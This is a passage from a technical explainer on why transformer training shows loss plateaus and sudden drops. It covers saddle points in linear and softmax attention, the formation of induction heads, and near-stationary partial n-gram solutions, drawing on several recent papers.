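where *S* is the sum of all the variances. If $\lambda_d$ is 1 and the prompts are very long, this becomes d*v*/d*t* = *v*²(1 − *v*³), which is exactly the three-factor model. The wait is about 1/($\lambda_d^2$ *v*(0)), so a direction with half the variance takes four times as long from the same starting size.

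This reduction to one equation rests partly on an assumption. Zhang and colleagues verify that the stationary points exist, but they don't prove that training always visits them in this order. They show that small heads grow fastest along the strongest unlearned direction, then assume that each head aligns exactly with that direction, and check the result in simulations. The numerical solutions closely follow the simulated value weights.

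The theory also predicts how high each plateau should be. Once the network has learned *m* directions, the loss is

$$L_m = S - \sum_{d=1}^{m}\lambda_d\left(1+\frac{1+S/\lambda_d}{N}\right)^{-1}$$

In the main test, the variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with 31 examples per prompt and four heads. The loss starts at 1, and by the formula, the later levels should be about 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14. Six runs starting from different random weights levelled off at these values. With unlimited examples, each drop would equal the variance of the direction learned, so the levels would be 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

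This match in height is better evidence for saddles than the shape of the curve alone. The timing is less regular, and it varies more across the six runs for later drops, because each drop depends on the random size of an unused head and on how much that head had grown during the earlier stages.

At each plateau the network performs principal component regression, a cruder version of the final method that estimates the rule only along the directions the network has learned. Suppose the principal directions are the four coordinate axes, the hidden rule is *c* = (2, −1, 3, 1) and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the right answer is 5. With long prompts, the network answers 0 on the first plateau, 2, 1 and 4 on the next three, and finally 5. The second drop in loss makes the answer to this prompt worse, changing it from 2 to 1, even though the average loss falls.

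Real attention heads have key and query matrices of higher rank, so each head acts as if it had several pairs of key and query vectors sharing one value weight. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight input dimensions and nine heads. The loss had eight plateaus at rank 1, four clear ones at rank 2, and only two at rank 4, with brief pauses or none in between. The first pair in a head grows slowly because the key, query and value weights all start small. By the time the second pair grows, the value weight is already large and gives it a strong gradient. Long waits therefore happen once per head rather than once per direction. In practical transformers, the rank times the number of heads usually equals the input dimension, which in this model would give about as many clear plateaus as heads.

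Plateaus can appear even when some directions have equal variance. In runs with variances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, rank-one heads often learned these directions one at a time because some heads happened to start larger than others. For some random starts, the network skipped a plateau.

### How much of the delay comes from the parametrisation?

All these versions can solve the same task, so we can ask how much of the delay comes from the task and how much from the way the weights multiply. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) offers a useful comparison because it also uses one head of linear attention with a merged key-query matrix, but fixes the value matrix at the identity instead of training it.

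With the value fixed, the prediction is linear in the trained weights. If we collect those weights in a vector *u*, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -A\,u + b$$

where *A* and *b* depend only on the training data and the weight decay. Each eigenvector of *A* gives one combination of weights that approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. The training loss falls fastest at the start and slows from then on. It has no saddle, and Bai and Huang start their simulations from weights of exactly zero. In the models of Zhang and colleagues, training from that point would never move.

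Bai and Huang study when the network memorises its training prompts and when it generalises, which in their model depends on the number of training tasks. They don't discuss plateaus, but their equations show that in-context learning doesn't have to begin with a delay. In the earlier example with *D* = 4, *N* = 31 and variance 1 in every direction, the network is halfway to its solution at time 0.6 if the value weight is fixed at 1, compared with 2.4 or 3.6 if the value weight also has to grow.

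*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) solves a third model, in which the loss again falls in several steps, but each wait grows only logarithmically as the starting weights get smaller. The model merges the keys and queries but trains a full value matrix, because the outputs in its task are vectors. The paper assumes that the hidden rules and the inputs share the same principal directions. Each direction then has its own value weight and key-query weight, and the product of the two follows a separate logistic equation.

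Merging the keys and queries therefore isn't enough to produce a single drop. In Zhang and colleagues' merged model, all directions share value weights, so every direction can learn quickly once those weights have grown. When each direction has its own value weight, each can have its own delay. The rank experiments also fit this pattern.

The three sets of equations give the following times for each direction to reach half its final strength. The variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt has 31 examples. Trained values, keys and queries start at 0.01 and point along the right directions from the start.

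| Trained weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | If the weights start ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged key-query matrix, value fixed at 1 (Bai and Huang) | 10 | 23 | 73 | 510 | almost no change |
| Merged key-query matrix and value matrix (Mainali and Teixeira) | 31 | 57 | 133 | 560 | adds between 14 and 230 |
| Separate rank-one keys and queries, and value weights (Zhang and colleagues) | 620 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | about ten times longer |

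For the strongest direction, nearly all of the 620 units come from having three small factors, since the task itself takes only about 10. The weakest direction is slow in every row. Even with the value fixed, it needs 510 units, because inputs that vary little along a direction produce a shallow gradient there. This slowness doesn't involve a saddle, and learning doesn't speed up later.

These proportions depend on the fixed value weight and the starting weights. Fixing the value weight at 2 instead of 1 would make the first row four times faster. If the separate weights start at 0.4 instead of 0.01, the strongest direction needs about 11 units, roughly the same as with the value weight fixed.

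### Larger starting weights

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights from 0.1 down to 0.000001 in the merged model and from 0.8 down to 0.02 in the separate model. Larger starting weights shortened every plateau in both models. At the largest sizes, the plateaus vanished and the loss fell exponentially from the start.

Intermediate sizes gave curves that looked like a mixture of the two, with some early progress and then a faster fall. Zhang and colleagues compare these curves with the formation of induction heads in language models, where training also starts from weights of ordinary size. The resemblance is only visual, and their equations don't cover the intermediate range.

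### Adding the softmax

An untrained softmax head averages over its context, but this doesn't shorten the delay in this task. The rule and query are random, so the mean of the earlier outputs is uncorrelated with the answer. Changing the value weights therefore doesn't help until the keys and queries begin to match similar inputs.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the softmax and kept the rest of the set-up. The merged version still had one abrupt drop in loss, and the separate rank-one version still had several. Training was noticeably slower between those drops, though the theory for linear attention doesn't predict how long these slow phases last.

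*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the two kinds of attention behave alike. The researchers trained softmax heads on five-dimensional inputs with 40 noisy examples per prompt, using Adam and ordinary random starting weights. Training reduced the useful weights in each head to two numbers: ω, which sets how strongly the head favours examples similar to the query, and μ, which multiplies the outputs the head collects.

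In the network with two heads, one head learned a positive ω and the other a negative ω of the same size, about 0.13. Their values of μ were also opposite, at about 3.5 and −3.5. The first head weights an example with similarity *s* in proportion to $e^{0.13s}$, the second in proportion to $e^{-0.13s}$, and the network subtracts one from the other. For small similarities the difference is close to 0.26*s*, as in linear attention. A single softmax head can't cancel its nonlinear part this way, and it made larger errors.

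He and colleagues also derive an approximate loss for small weights, which contains a term −2μω for each head. This term plays the same role as −*ab* in the two-factor model and again makes the origin a strict saddle. Once the weights have grown, higher-order terms make the sizes of ω in different heads converge. The growth is more complicated than in linear attention, because the size of ω overshoots and then shrinks while the positive heads' total μ keeps rising.

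Their analysis treats the key-query product as one number and the output-value product as another, but a real head trains all four matrices. If all four started small, the rule for products of *r* factors would make the wait grow with the inverse square of their size, faster than in any row of the table. None of these papers derives that result for softmax attention, and ordinary starting weights are not small enough for the rule to apply cleanly.

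### The remaining simplifications

Zhang and colleagues start with zero for the attention weights that would let the outputs $y_n$ take part in the matching or let the inputs $x_n$ feed directly into the prediction. The best solution doesn't need these weights, and they stay at exactly zero because their average gradient vanishes when the rules average to zero. Starting them slightly away from zero seems to do little harm, because Mainali and Teixeira found that training pushes the corresponding weights in their model back towards zero.

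The argument fails if some rules recur. When Zhang and colleagues used one fixed rule in 20% to 100% of the training sequences, the network also learned that rule in its weights. The larger the share, the lower the training loss was right after the first drop. The solved equations don't cover this mixture, which is closer to language data.

Training only on the final answer is a harmless simplification. Language models are trained to predict at every position in a sequence, so some of their predictions have very little context. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every output, the only change to the equations was that 1/*N* became its average over the context lengths. For contexts of 1 to 31 examples, that average is about 0.13, the same as for a fixed context of nearly eight examples. The loss plateaus were higher, as predicted, but the sudden drops remained.

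The equations also describe gradient flow on the average loss over an unlimited supply of new sequences, so they leave out the noise of small batches. Larger simulations with 32 and 64 input dimensions gave noisier curves with a similar shape.

The restriction to one layer is harder to dismiss, because all the factors multiplied together here belong to the same head, whereas an induction head spans two layers.

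## Why does an induction head form so late and so fast?

The two layers of an induction head, and the output stage that turns the copied token into a prediction, are each useless without the others. This dependence can make training start at a saddle point, as it did in the product models. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reduced the whole system to three numbers and found a saddle only when every possible label appears in every prompt. Otherwise training starts on a gentle slope and later reaches a very steep one.

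### The labelling task

Each sequence lists eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a target item whose label the network must predict. An item is a vector of 63 numbers that belongs to one of *K* classes. Items from the same class are similar but not identical, and each class has one of 32 labels. At least one item in the context belongs to the target's class, so the network can find that item and copy its label. It could also memorise the label of every class. For the experiments on the jump, Reddy included sequences made only of new classes with random labels (80% of the training data in one example), which the network can't memorise.

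The network has two attention layers with one head each. A small classifier then gives a probability to each of the 32 labels. Reddy trained it by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and ran each experiment from six random starts.

Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first, then jumped to 100%. The attention patterns showed no visible structure during the slow phase, so it wasn't obvious why accuracy was rising. Reddy's explanation is that the network had learned to guess from the eight labels in the context instead of all 32. This raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5% without the network having to match items. Four measurements support this explanation.

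| Measurement | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability that the network predicts some label from the context | slow phase |
| Second-layer attention from the target to all labels in the context | slow phase |
| First-layer attention from each token to the one before it | jump |
| Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | jump |

Reddy describes all four as progress measures, but the two attention patterns that make up the induction head change at the same time as accuracy, not before it.

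### Reducing the circuit to two numbers

Either change in the slow phase might trigger the jump. To separate them, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a hand-built version that has only three trainable numbers. Each token keeps its own content and has an initially empty buffer, where the first layer writes a weighted average of the tokens up to that point. The number *p* sets how heavily this average weights the preceding token, and *m* sets how strongly the target attends to tokens whose buffer matches it. A third number lets the target generally attend more to labels than to items. The classifier stays fully trainable.

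This small model reproduced all four curves, including the jump, though the jump came sooner. Reddy then fixed the third number at zero, so the target could no longer favour labels in general. The jump still happened in the same way, which rules out general attention to labels as its trigger.

With only *p*, *m* and the classifier, the model also reproduced how the data affect the balance between in-context and in-weights learning. More classes, more variation within a class, and more repetition of a class within a sequence favoured in-context learning, as they did in the full network. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that three dimensions of the weights account for the emergence of an induction head in a modified two-layer transformer.

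In the small model, *p*, *m* and a classifier are enough to produce a jump. A real network may have other slow parts that this model leaves out, since it is hand-built to copy information into the right place from the start. Clamping experiments, which hold chosen parts of a network fixed during training, can test the other parts.

### One loss, three nested parameters

To write the loss as a formula, Reddy simplified the classifier as well. It now compares its input with one learned vector per label, and a single number *c* describes how much better each vector matches its own label than the other labels. (The paper writes β₁, α and ξ for *p*, *m* and *c*.) With *N* items in the context and *L* possible labels, the calculation has three steps:

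1. In the first layer, the correct label attends to the item before it with weight $e^p/(e^p+N)$. The *N* in the denominator approximates the number of competing tokens, which really depends on the label's position.
2. In the second layer, the target gives the correct label a score *s*, which is *m* times that weight. The other 2*N* tokens score zero. The correct label therefore receives a share $e^s/(e^s+2N)$ of the attention, and every other token receives $1/(e^s+2N)$.
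3. The classifier multiplies differences in attention by *c*. This gives the correct label a lead *z* over each other label in the context, and a lead *z′* over each label that is absent from it.

Put together, these steps give

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z=\frac{e^s-1}{e^s+2N}\,c, \qquad z'=\frac{e^s}{e^s+2N}\,c, \qquad s=\frac{m\,e^p}{e^p+N}$$

The parameter *p* affects the loss only through *s*, and *s* affects it only through the two leads, which are proportional to *c*. The formula leaves out the noise from small training batches and the irrelevant content that the target picks up from the items.

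### Why the classifier has to move first

Suppose all three parameters start at zero. The classifier then gives every label the same probability, whatever the attention layers deliver to it, so changing *m* or *p* has no effect on the loss. Near this point the gradient for *m* is proportional to *c*, and the gradient for *p* is proportional to *m* times *c*. Only *c* has a slope at the start:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial c} = -\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

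With eight items there are 17 tokens, including the target, and each gets 1/17 of the attention. Raising *c* therefore gives every label in the context a lead of *c*/17 over every absent label. At the start, the absent labels have a combined probability of (*L* − *N*)/*L*, which is three quarters for 32 labels. The slope therefore has a magnitude of 0.75/17, or about 0.044. It is small because the classifier receives an equal average of all 17 tokens, in which no label stands out.

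As *c* grows, *m* begins to receive a gradient, and once *m* has grown, *p* does too. Early on, *c* increases in proportion to time *t*, *m* to *t*² and *p* to *t*⁴. The table shows gradient flow on this loss, starting from exactly zero, for 32 labels and eight items, in the same time units as before.

| Time | *c* | First-layer attention from the correct label to its item | Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | Loss |
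|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% | 6% | 3.47 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 12% | 6% | 3.37 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 25% | 8% | 3.18 |
| 95 | 4.6 | 42% | 13% | 2.94 |
| 98 | 5.2 | 76% | 47% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 86% | 75% | 0.4 |

The loss falls by about 0.3 in the first 90 units of time and by about 2.8 in the next ten. This drop, which Reddy calls a cliff, is steep because the parameters amplify one another and because the softmax contains exponentials. A larger *p* raises the score *s*, and while the attention on the correct label is still small, it grows almost exponentially with *s*. The clearer signal then increases the gradients for all three parameters.

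This also fits the smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues. If we set the first-layer attention in the formula to 100% from the start, only *m* and *c* have to grow. The loss then reaches half its starting value at about time 28 instead of 98, even though the slope for *c* is still gentle.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023), by Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, provides independent evidence for this order. They froze some layers of a two-layer transformer for the first 300 training steps and found that the second layer's output matrix can and must be learned before the key and query matrices. The output matrix turns an attended token into a prediction, much as the classifier does in Reddy's network. Learning it was not enough for good accuracy, but it helped the attention layers learn afterward.

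### A shallow gradient or a saddle

With 32 labels and eight items, the loss has a slope at the starting point, so that point is not a saddle point. The runs in the table start from weights of exactly zero and the circuit still forms, whereas the two-factor model never learns if it starts from zero. Smaller starting weights therefore can't make the circuit's delay arbitrarily long. The circuit forms late and fast because the loss slopes gently at first and then drops steeply.

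The gradient is zero in the two directions that build the induction head. This is close to the narrower saddle-point explanation needed for language models, except that here improvement elsewhere in the network eventually causes the circuit to start forming.

The picture changes when *L* = *N*, so that every possible label appears exactly once in the context. Guessing a label from the context is now no better than guessing any label, and the slope for *c* is zero. For small values the loss is approximately

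$$\mathcal{L} \approx \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N(N+1)(2N+1)}\;m\,c$$

This has the same form as the −*ab* term in the two-factor model, so the origin is now a strict saddle. For eight labels the coefficient is only 0.0057. If *m* and *c* both start at 0.01, they take about 800 units of time to reach 1, and about 400 more if they start at 0.001. With 32 labels, *m* starts at zero and reaches 1 in about 80 units.

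Training can also leave the saddle in two directions, because the product *mc* is positive when both numbers are positive and when both are negative. If both are positive, the target attends to the correct label and the classifier raises that label's probability, which is the in-context solution. If both are negative, the target attends to the correct label less than to the others, and the classifier lowers the probability of the labels it receives most strongly. This process of elimination works poorly because removing one token from an average of 17 barely changes the average. The lead *z* can then be at most one sixteenth of the size of *c*, whereas it can approach *c* when both numbers are positive.

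Reddy simulated training from two points near the origin. One path led to the in-context solution and the other gradually approached a poor minimum. (In the three-parameter formula, the loss on the poor path could in principle keep creeping down as *c* becomes more negative.)

Reddy then trained the small model, with its full classifier, on sequences with eight labels and eight items. Two of six runs learned the in-context solution. The other four improved slowly in a different way and settled at a worse solution. Reddy also trained the original two-layer network six times for each of several combinations of *L* and *N*. It learned the in-context solution reliably when *L* was larger than *N*, but not when they were equal.

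These results are good evidence that the easy intermediate step matters. They are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the loss surface, since six runs are too few to tell how often each path occurs, and reducing the number of labels changes the classifier's task as well as the slope. Still, the prediction was fairly specific, because if the delay came only from the difficulty of matching items, there would be no reason to expect training to fail with fewer labels.

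### The intrinsic curriculum

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of training tasks ordered from easy to hard. Reddy describes the network as having an intrinsic curriculum, one that nobody has to arrange. The same data contain an easy task, guessing any label from the context, and a harder one, finding the correct label. Solving the easy task gives the network a usable gradient for learning the harder one. Reddy links this to earlier work that used deliberate curricula to train transformers on difficult in-context tasks.

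Reddy suggests that large language models might learn a hierarchy of such tasks, in which each simple in-context skill speeds up the next. The paper does not test this idea, and Reddy notes that larger models may use different mechanisms.

Some language models use weight tying, where the same matrix represents tokens at the input and scores them at the output. Their output stage may therefore match tokens correctly from the start, which would make the slow phase unnecessary. In the three-parameter formula, though, a large starting value of *c* only shortens the wait, because *p* still has no gradient until *m* has grown.

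### A similar landscape without the classifier

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a task in which the output stage causes much less of the delay. Each sequence moves randomly among ten states according to its own table of transition probabilities (a Markov chain), and the network has to predict the next state. A simple strategy is to give each state a probability equal to its frequency in the sequence so far. A better one is to look up which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires an induction head.

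When the training data contained enough different chains, a two-layer transformer soon learned the simple strategy, used it for a long time, and then abruptly switched to the better one. At the switch, the first layer suddenly attended much more to the previous state, and the second layer to the states that had followed earlier matches. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them instead.

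To explain the switch, Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer. All ten states are statistically alike, so they could replace large parts of the weight matrices with single numbers. The prediction is a weighted mixture of four simple averages, such as the last state alone or the average of everything the second layer attends to. Training quickly removes the option of repeating the last state. The other three options are equivalent to the simple strategy as long as attention is uniform.

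Two numbers then dominate the rest of training, and they have the same roles as *p* and *m* above. The loss surface is nearly flat around *p* = *m* = 0, which corresponds to the plateau before the switch. It drops steeply once both are around 1, then flattens again at the induction-head solution, where the loss stays low. *c* has no counterpart here, because the network averages the states and reads its prediction directly from the result. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss can therefore occur without an untrained classifier.

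A rough calculation says that the origin is a saddle. If we replace the sums over a long sequence by their averages, the first term that lowers the loss is the product *pm*. But this doesn't explain why training always moves towards positive values of *p* and *m*, since two negative values would also lower the loss. Gibson and colleagues therefore calculated the small terms that the rough version discards. For a sequence of length *N*, and with each of the three remaining options weighted equally, the loss near the origin is about

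$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - \frac{1}{3N}\Bigl[\,I\,\ln N\,(m + pm) + F_1\,p\,\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss of the simple strategy, and *I* and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. Besides the product *pm*, the formula contains separate terms in *m* and *p*. The loss therefore has a nonzero slope at the origin, so the origin is not a saddle point.

Both slopes come from weak statistical accidents in the data:

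- The slope for *p* exists because these random chains return to the same state after two steps slightly more often than chance, about 10.8% of the time instead of 10%. The state just before the current one is therefore a weak clue to the next one, and attending to it helps a little even without an induction head.
- The slope for *m* exists because the first layer initially averages over everything up to each position. If state B often follows state A, the average stored at a B tends to contain slightly more A than usual. When the current state is A, attending to positions with more A in their average therefore favours B. The effect at position *i* is only about 1/*i*, but it adds up over the sequence to roughly ln *N*.

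These slopes are shallow. For *N* = 1,024, the constant $F_1$ is about 0.08, and at a learning rate of 1, *p* grows by only about 0.27 in 10,000 steps if nothing else contributes. The slope for *p* also comes mainly from a part of the mixture that the final solution doesn't use. Gibson and colleagues call these biases "fortuitously oriented" because they happen to point towards the induction head without reflecting how it works.

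The researchers tested this by removing one of the slopes. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last state at random, which destroys the two-step clue but leaves the longer patterns intact. According to the formula, *m* should still grow in proportion to time, while *p* should now depend on *m* and grow in proportion to time squared. Both parameters grew as predicted in the simplified transformer. This is a more direct test than Reddy's comparison of *L* and *N*, because it changes a single state per sequence and checks a prediction of how each parameter will grow.

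It also helps explain why some of Reddy's runs failed. In the Markov task, the small slopes push every run in the useful direction. When every label appears in every context, the simplified loss has no such slope, so tiny differences near the saddle determine which way each run goes.

The argument against a saddle depends on treating *p* and *m* as single numbers that training can change directly. In a network with ordinary weight matrices, *m* is a product of the embedding matrix (which appears twice), a value matrix, a key matrix and a query matrix. If all of these were zero, none of them would receive a gradient through *m*, and training would again start slowly, as it does in the product models.

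Gibson and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a less simplified network. With large starting weights, *m* still grew roughly in proportion to time, and much faster than before. With small starting weights, neither *p* nor *m* followed the simple growth laws. Training on the same data can therefore move steadily down a slope or stall near a saddle, depending on the size of the starting weights.

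The formula also predicts how the delay varies with sequence length. This prediction held in the less simplified network when it was trained with plain gradient descent and had a learned bias for relative position added to its attention scores. The prediction failed when the bias was replaced by rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys and was used in the researchers' original transformer.

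## Why does training pause at partly correct solutions?

The transformer that Gibson and colleagues trained paused once, when its loss matched that of a simple counting strategy, before it learned a better one. On harder sequence tasks, training pauses several times, each time at the loss of a different partial solution. The linear regression models behaved similarly, and at each plateau they performed principal component regression on one more direction than at the plateau before. For token sequences, the partial solutions are simple enough to compute by hand and build into a transformer's weights. The gradient at those weights is almost zero, even though many of the predictions are badly wrong.

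### Counting tokens in the context

An *n*-gram model predicts each token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it. A unigram model uses no previous tokens, a bigram model uses one, and a trigram model uses two. In the in-context *n*-gram task, every training sequence comes from its own random table of probabilities, so the network has to estimate the table from the sequence itself. The Markov chain task of Gibson and colleagues is the bigram version.

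Take the sequence A B C B A B C A B and ask what comes next.

| Strategy | Tokens counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Unigram | all nine | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Bigram | those that followed an earlier B: C, A, C | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Trigram | those that followed an earlier A B: C, C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros come from having so few observations. If every possible bigram table is equally likely, the best estimate adds one to each count, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6.

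Each strategy also has its own average loss. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B. From A it stays in A with probability 90%, and from B it stays in B with probability 60%. Over a long sequence it spends 80% of its time in A. Uniform prediction then has a loss of 0.69 nats, unigram prediction 0.50 and bigram prediction 0.39. A network that learned these strategies in turn would plateau at 0.69 and again at 0.50.

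### From uniform to unigram to bigram

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on random Markov chains with two or three states. The networks began with uniform predictions. Their loss fell quickly to the unigram level, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped close to the level of the best bigram estimate. In one-layer transformers, the loss never dropped a second time.

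Different predictors can have the same average loss, so a plateau at the unigram strategy's loss doesn't prove that the network is counting tokens. Edelman and colleagues therefore also measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each strategy, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On the plateau, the predictions were much closer to the unigram strategy. At the second drop in loss, they moved away from the unigram strategy and towards the bigram strategy. The attention patterns changed from nearly uniform to those of an induction head.

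On trigram data, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages of prediction: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Networks with one head per layer did no better than the bigram strategy.

### Does the simpler solution delay the better one?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram stage helps by changing the training chains. These ranged from chains where unigram counts were the best possible predictor to chains where they were no better than uniform guessing. The researchers tested all the networks on the original kind of chain. Those trained without a useful unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau.

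This suggests that the simpler solution delays learning the better one, but removing the simpler solution also changes how much the network can gain from the better one. If the two-state chain above had a 90% chance of staying in its current state at each step, it would visit both states equally often, so unigram prediction would have the same loss as uniform prediction. Bigram prediction would then improve on unigram prediction by 0.37 nats, compared with 0.11 in the original example. The larger gain could itself make learning faster.

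Edelman and colleagues also offer a mechanism derived from a simplified linear model. Its first layer has one weight for each distance it can look back, and its second layer has a matrix that compares tokens. When all the weights start equal, the first gradient step usefully pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but it pushes the first layer mainly towards looking at the current token instead of the previous one. A first layer that looks at the current token, combined with a second layer that treats all tokens alike, computes unigram counts. The weight for looking back by one becomes the largest only at the second step.

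The first layer's useful signal therefore depends on progress in the second layer. On the special chains without a unigram signal, the strong initial push towards the current token disappears. The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour looking back three, five or another odd number of tokens, although only looking back one token helps. Edelman and colleagues found the same odd pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. This is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of how real transformers learn. However, the simplified model spends little or no time at the unigram solution, so it can't explain how long the plateau lasts.

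In Reddy's labelling task, by contrast, the easy solution helped because it trained the classifier. Unigram prediction may help less because it works with uniform attention, which the network later has to replace.

### How large errors can give no gradient

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus through the gradient of the loss. Let *p*(*s*|*x*) be the true probability that token *s* follows sequence *x* under that sequence's own table, and let $p_\theta(s|x)$ be the network's prediction. The average loss on the next token is

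$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_s p(s|x)\,\ln p_\theta(s|x)$$

The network's probabilities always add up to one, so the sum of $p_\theta\,\partial\ln p_\theta$ over all tokens is zero. Adding that sum to the derivative changes nothing and gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\sum_s \underbrace{\bigl(p_\theta(s|x)-p(s|x)\bigr)}_{\text{prediction error}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(s|x)}{\partial\theta_i}}_{\text{score}}$$

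The score is how much the network's log-probabilities would change if weight *i* changed slightly. The gradient is the average of error times score, so it can be zero even when the errors are large.

Suppose the data are trigrams and the last token is B. The true probability that the next token is C is 60% if the token before B was A, and 20% if the token before B was C. Both cases are equally common, so a network that uses only the last token predicts 40%. This is 20 percentage points too low in the first case and 20 too high in the second. For a weight that affects both predictions in the same way, the two errors produce equal and opposite gradients, which cancel.

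The network can improve only if some weight affects the two cases differently. Otherwise, the network's mistakes produce no gradient.

Varre and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose that at some setting of the weights, every score depends only on the sequence's table and its last few tokens, *u*. Averaging over the older tokens first then replaces *p*(*s*|*x*) in the gradient with *p*(*s*|*u*), the true probability given only those last tokens. If the network already predicts *p*(*s*|*u*), the gradient is zero. The network is as accurate as it can be with the information it uses, and no small change to a single weight would make it use more.

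### Building the partial solutions

The next step is to show that a transformer has weights that meet this condition. Varre and colleagues use a two-layer network with *n* − 1 heads in the first layer and one in the second. The network stores each first-layer head's output in a separate block instead of adding the outputs together. The second layer's value matrix is fixed, so the network predicts by averaging the tokens that the second layer attends to.

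For the full *n*-gram solution, the first head copies the token one place back, the second copies the token two places back, and so on. The second layer then scores each position *j* by how many of its preceding tokens match the end of the sequence:

$$\text{score}_j = c\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\mathbf{1}\{x_{j-l}=x_{T+1-l}\}$$

Here *T* is the length of the sequence, *c* sets the size of the weights, and the symbol **1** equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the nine-token example, a trigram network gives the Cs at positions 3 and 7 a score of 2*c* each, because A B comes before both. The A at position 5 comes after C B and gets only *c*. When *c* is large, the softmax puts almost all the attention on the two Cs, as in the trigram row of the table.

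Varre and colleagues build a simpler *k*-gram solution in the same network by switching off the heads that fetch tokens more than *k* − 1 places back. They set those heads' value matrices to zero and remove the parts of the second layer's query and key matrices that would compare the missing tokens. For example, switching off the second head turns the trigram network into a bigram network.

The second layer has no access to the older tokens, and positions that receive almost no attention have almost no effect on the gradient. The positions that do receive attention all have the same recent history. The condition for a zero gradient therefore holds, apart from errors that shrink as sequences get longer and weights get larger.

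### Plateaus at the predicted losses

Varre and colleagues trained this two-layer network with the Adam optimiser on trigram data, using a five-token vocabulary and sequences of 32 tokens. At first, both heads in the first layer attended uniformly to earlier tokens. On a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the network behaved like a bigram estimator. The loss fell again when the second head switched to the token two places back. In another run on 4-gram data, the plateaus in test loss matched the losses of the simpler estimators. A more general attention-only transformer went through the same stages.

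In the trained network's bigram solution, the second head copied the same token as the first, whereas in the main construction it switches off. The theory also covers this case, because the gradient still nearly vanishes when several heads copy the same recent token, as long as none copies an older one.

### Why the points are only near-stationary

For finite sequences and weights, Varre and colleagues bound the size of the gradient, up to constants, by

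$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert p(\cdot|u)-\hat p_k\bigr\rVert^2 \;+\; T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the *k*-gram estimate from the sequence. Both terms vanish if *T* and *c* grow together, so Varre and colleagues call these settings near-stationary points.

The second term comes from the softmax, which never gives a position exactly zero attention. This term shrinks quickly as *c* grows. With 32 tokens, $T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}$ is about 0.5 when *c* is 5 and 0.005 when *c* is 10.

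The first term is a bigger problem, because it comes from estimating probabilities with a limited number of examples. Varre and colleagues write that it shrinks exponentially with sequence length, but the mean squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks only in proportion to 1/*T*. Their conclusion still holds, since the term would fall roughly as 1/√*T* if *c* grew in proportion to *T*. In their trigram experiment, however, a given token occurs only about six times per sequence on average. This is well outside the range where the theorem guarantees a tiny gradient, yet the predicted plateaus still appear.

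Strict counting isn't a good strategy for sequences that short, because the bigram row of the table gives B a probability of zero and the loss would be infinite if B came next. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction head with moderate weights avoids this by blending full matches with weaker ones. For a bigram head, each token that follows a match counts $e^{\beta}$ times as much as one that doesn't, where β measures the strength of the matching weights.

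| Matching strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 31% | 15% | 54% |
| very large | 33% | 0% | 67% |

These are the predictions for the nine-token example. At β = 0 the head counts every token after the first, and at very large β it gives the strict bigram estimate. The middle row is close to the best estimate from earlier. D'Angelo and colleagues found this kind of blending in trained transformers. When every sequence began with a fixed marker, the networks could also attend to it, which has the same effect as adding a constant to each count. These results describe networks at the end of training, but they make it likely that networks on a plateau also use softened versions of the *k*-gram strategies.

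In Gibson and colleagues' formula, the small slopes at the unigram plateau shrink as sequences get longer. If training uses only the final prediction, the time spent on the plateau grows roughly as *N*/ln *N* for sequences of length *N*, so going from 256 to 1,024 tokens makes it about 3.2 times as long. If training uses every position, the time grows more slowly, as *N*/(ln *N*)², because the short contexts near the start of each sequence still provide a steeper slope.

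### How these points differ from the saddle at zero

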